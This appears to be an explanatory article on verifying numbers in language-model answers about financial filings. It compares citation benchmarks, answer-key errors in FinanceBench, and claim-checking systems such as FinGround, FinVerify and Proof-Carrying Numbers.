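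Retrieving more passages also weakens the check. If 20 passages each held 69 distinct numbers with no overlap, the program would search 1,380 numbers, more than the median filing contains. Checking a figure against the retrieved text would then be nearly as useless as checking it against the whole filing.

Checking only the page that the model cites would keep the number of accidental matches down, provided that the model cites the right page. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents, which averaged 41 pages. The models saw images of the pages and had to mark the paragraph, table or figure that supported each answer. Some of the results:

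| Model | Answer score (out of 100) | Good answer with supporting citation (%) | Evidence pages cited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.2 | 7.5 | 31.1 |

The answer score is an average rating, so subtracting the next column from it doesn't give the share of correct answers with bad citations, but the gap is still large enough to matter for most models. In one case, GPT-5.4 correctly gave the hourly rate for a technical lead in the first renewal year of a contract as $170, but cited a different price table, where the rate was $145. A program that looked for 170 in the cited table would probably have flagged the correct answer as an error.

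For a page check, the last column is the most relevant. GPT-5.4 missed about a sixth of the pages with essential evidence, and the small Qwen model missed more than two-thirds. A model can raise its score in that column by citing extra pages, which bring more accidental matches, so a high score can be less useful than it looks.

Part of the problem in open-weight models comes from the citation format the test requires. Ma and colleagues required models to give coordinates for a box on the page. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, repeated the test on 719 of the questions with six open-weight models, but let the models quote their evidence instead. A second program then found the region that best matched each quotation.

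The share of good answers that lacked a proper citation was 82% to 97% when models cited evidence by coordinates and 39% to 65% when they quoted it. Qwen3-VL 8B located 30.7% of the evidence on the right page with coordinates and 63.2% with quotations. Quoting is therefore the better basis for a check, but the matching program always returns some region, even for a quotation that the model made up. A system should therefore confirm that the quoted words are in the document before checking the figure.

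Even a genuine quotation can come from the wrong place. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues point out in *FinRank* (2026) that similar facts recur across a filing's sections, a company's reporting periods and comparable companies, so a numerically correct answer can rest on the wrong evidence.

### Hundredfold differences in the answer key

Any estimate of a check's accuracy also depends on the answer key. Tesseract Academy compared two files in the FinanceBench release that give the reference answers. For 15 of the 51 numeric questions, the files differed by a factor of exactly 100. One file might give 1.9% where the other gave 0.019. A program that treated 0.019 as a percentage would mark a correct answer of 1.9% wrong.

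This doesn't affect the 57.4%, which relies on people's judgments of the answers, but it could affect any study that scores FinanceBench automatically from the second file. The release also numbers pages from zero, so a program that counts a PDF's pages from one will open the page before the right one. Tesseract Academy found this offset in all 187 evidence pages it could locate. A page check that didn't correct for it would flag correct answers as errors.

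### Checking one claim at a time

A more thorough check would confirm that the number belongs to the right company, line and year. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into individual claims and sorts them into six types, such as plain values, time periods, comparisons and calculated figures. For a plain value, the system extracts the number, unit, period and company and compares them with a table cell. If the answer gives Alder's 2024 revenue as $412 million, the system should compare 412 with the 2024 cell and find a contradiction, even though 412 is in the next column.

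FinGround handles calculated figures differently from Tesseract Academy. It identifies the formula from a library of 47, fetches the inputs and recalculates the result, allowing a difference of 0.5%. For a gross margin claim, the program fixes the formula before comparing results, so a figure can't pass just because some pair of numbers happens to produce it.

On 1,200 test answers, FinGround's detector found 90.2% of the hallucinated claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. On 50 claims with wrong values within 5% of the right ones, it found only 71.4%. The paper gives a margin of 6.3 points for that rate, but 50 claims would normally give a 95% margin of about 12.5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 59% and 84%.

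Errors of this size are common in the examples so far. Alder's real revenue is $457 million, so the invented $468 million is 2.4% too high, and $475 million, which swaps two digits, is 3.9% too high. An exact comparison would catch both errors, but it would also reject "about $460 million", which many readers would accept. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that numerical thresholds caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. They recommend that a person check every number where small errors matter.

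FinGround then rewrites the claims that fail. On the FinQA questions, with the same retrieved passages, 3.6% of FinGround's claims were hallucinated, compared with 11.3% of GPT-4o's. However, FinGround did not answer more questions correctly, scoring 75.1% to GPT-4o's 75.8%. Deleting the failed claims instead of rewriting them lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 63.8% across three sets of questions. But 4.1% of the rewritten claims contained a new error. In one case, the system changed a margin improvement of 3.2 percentage points to 1.2, when the correct figure was 1.1.

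### Rules instead of a second opinion

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract the claim, the inputs, and their periods and units, but fixed rules decide the verdict. These rules check the source, the dates, whether the inputs are comparable, the arithmetic, and the definition of the metric. The system accepts an answer only if it passes every relevant rule, rejects it if it clearly breaks one, and abstains if evidence is missing. *VeriFin* (2026) takes a similar approach and determines the inputs and the calculation independently of the answer it is checking.

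A figure can be wrong because it uses the wrong definition. An agent was asked how important one of Caterpillar's divisions was. It divided the division's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. It should have divided by the revenue of the reportable divisions, which would have given 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both denominators and its arithmetic was correct, so neither a page search nor a recalculation would have caught the error.

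The results depend strongly on the quality of the source. Against figures that companies had filed with machine-readable labels, FinVerify reached a decision on 596 of 600 answers and accepted one wrong answer. On 67 FinanceBench questions, 29 of the 33 answers it accepted were correct (87.9%), compared with 69.7% for an ordinary language-model judge. The count of four errors may be too high, because the accepted values appear in the benchmark's written answers or follow from them. But FinVerify accepted only about half of the 67 answers, so here too a person or another method needs to check the rest.

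Asking a language model for a second opinion is easier, but it can produce many false alarms. The trained critics for tables had some success at a narrower task. In *FinVerBench*, by contrast, models had to decide whether a company's financial statements were consistent, with a checklist of relationships to examine. In nine of 14 runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the 43 sound statements. In one run, the model found all 62 planted errors and raised no false alarms. It found 79% of the errors when the test's designer rounded the figures as real statements do, because rounding can hide a small discrepancy.

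### A mark for the numbers that match

The display is the last place where software can catch a wrong figure. Solatorio's Proof-Carrying Numbers marks each displayed figure that matches its linked record and puts a warning on any that fails the check. Only the display software can add the mark, so the model can't produce it by typing a tick or the word "verified".

How far readers can trust the mark depends on the rule for a match. In Solatorio's demonstration, the record for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 was 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the software attached a warning because the rule required an exact match. That rule would be sensible for a drug dose but not for a growth rate. A looser rule allows a margin if the text says "about". But with a margin of 5%, a model could swap two digits in Alder's revenue of $457 million, write "about $475 million", and still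 get the mark.

Unlike the page check, this system doesn't have to withhold anything, since unmarked numbers stay visible. It can't yet verify calculated figures, so Alder's growth of 10.9% would remain unmarked even if both revenues were marked. Solatorio also doesn't establish how reliably models attach the links or how readers respond to the marks. If a model omits most of its links, correct and invented numbers will look the same, and readers may start to ignore the marks.
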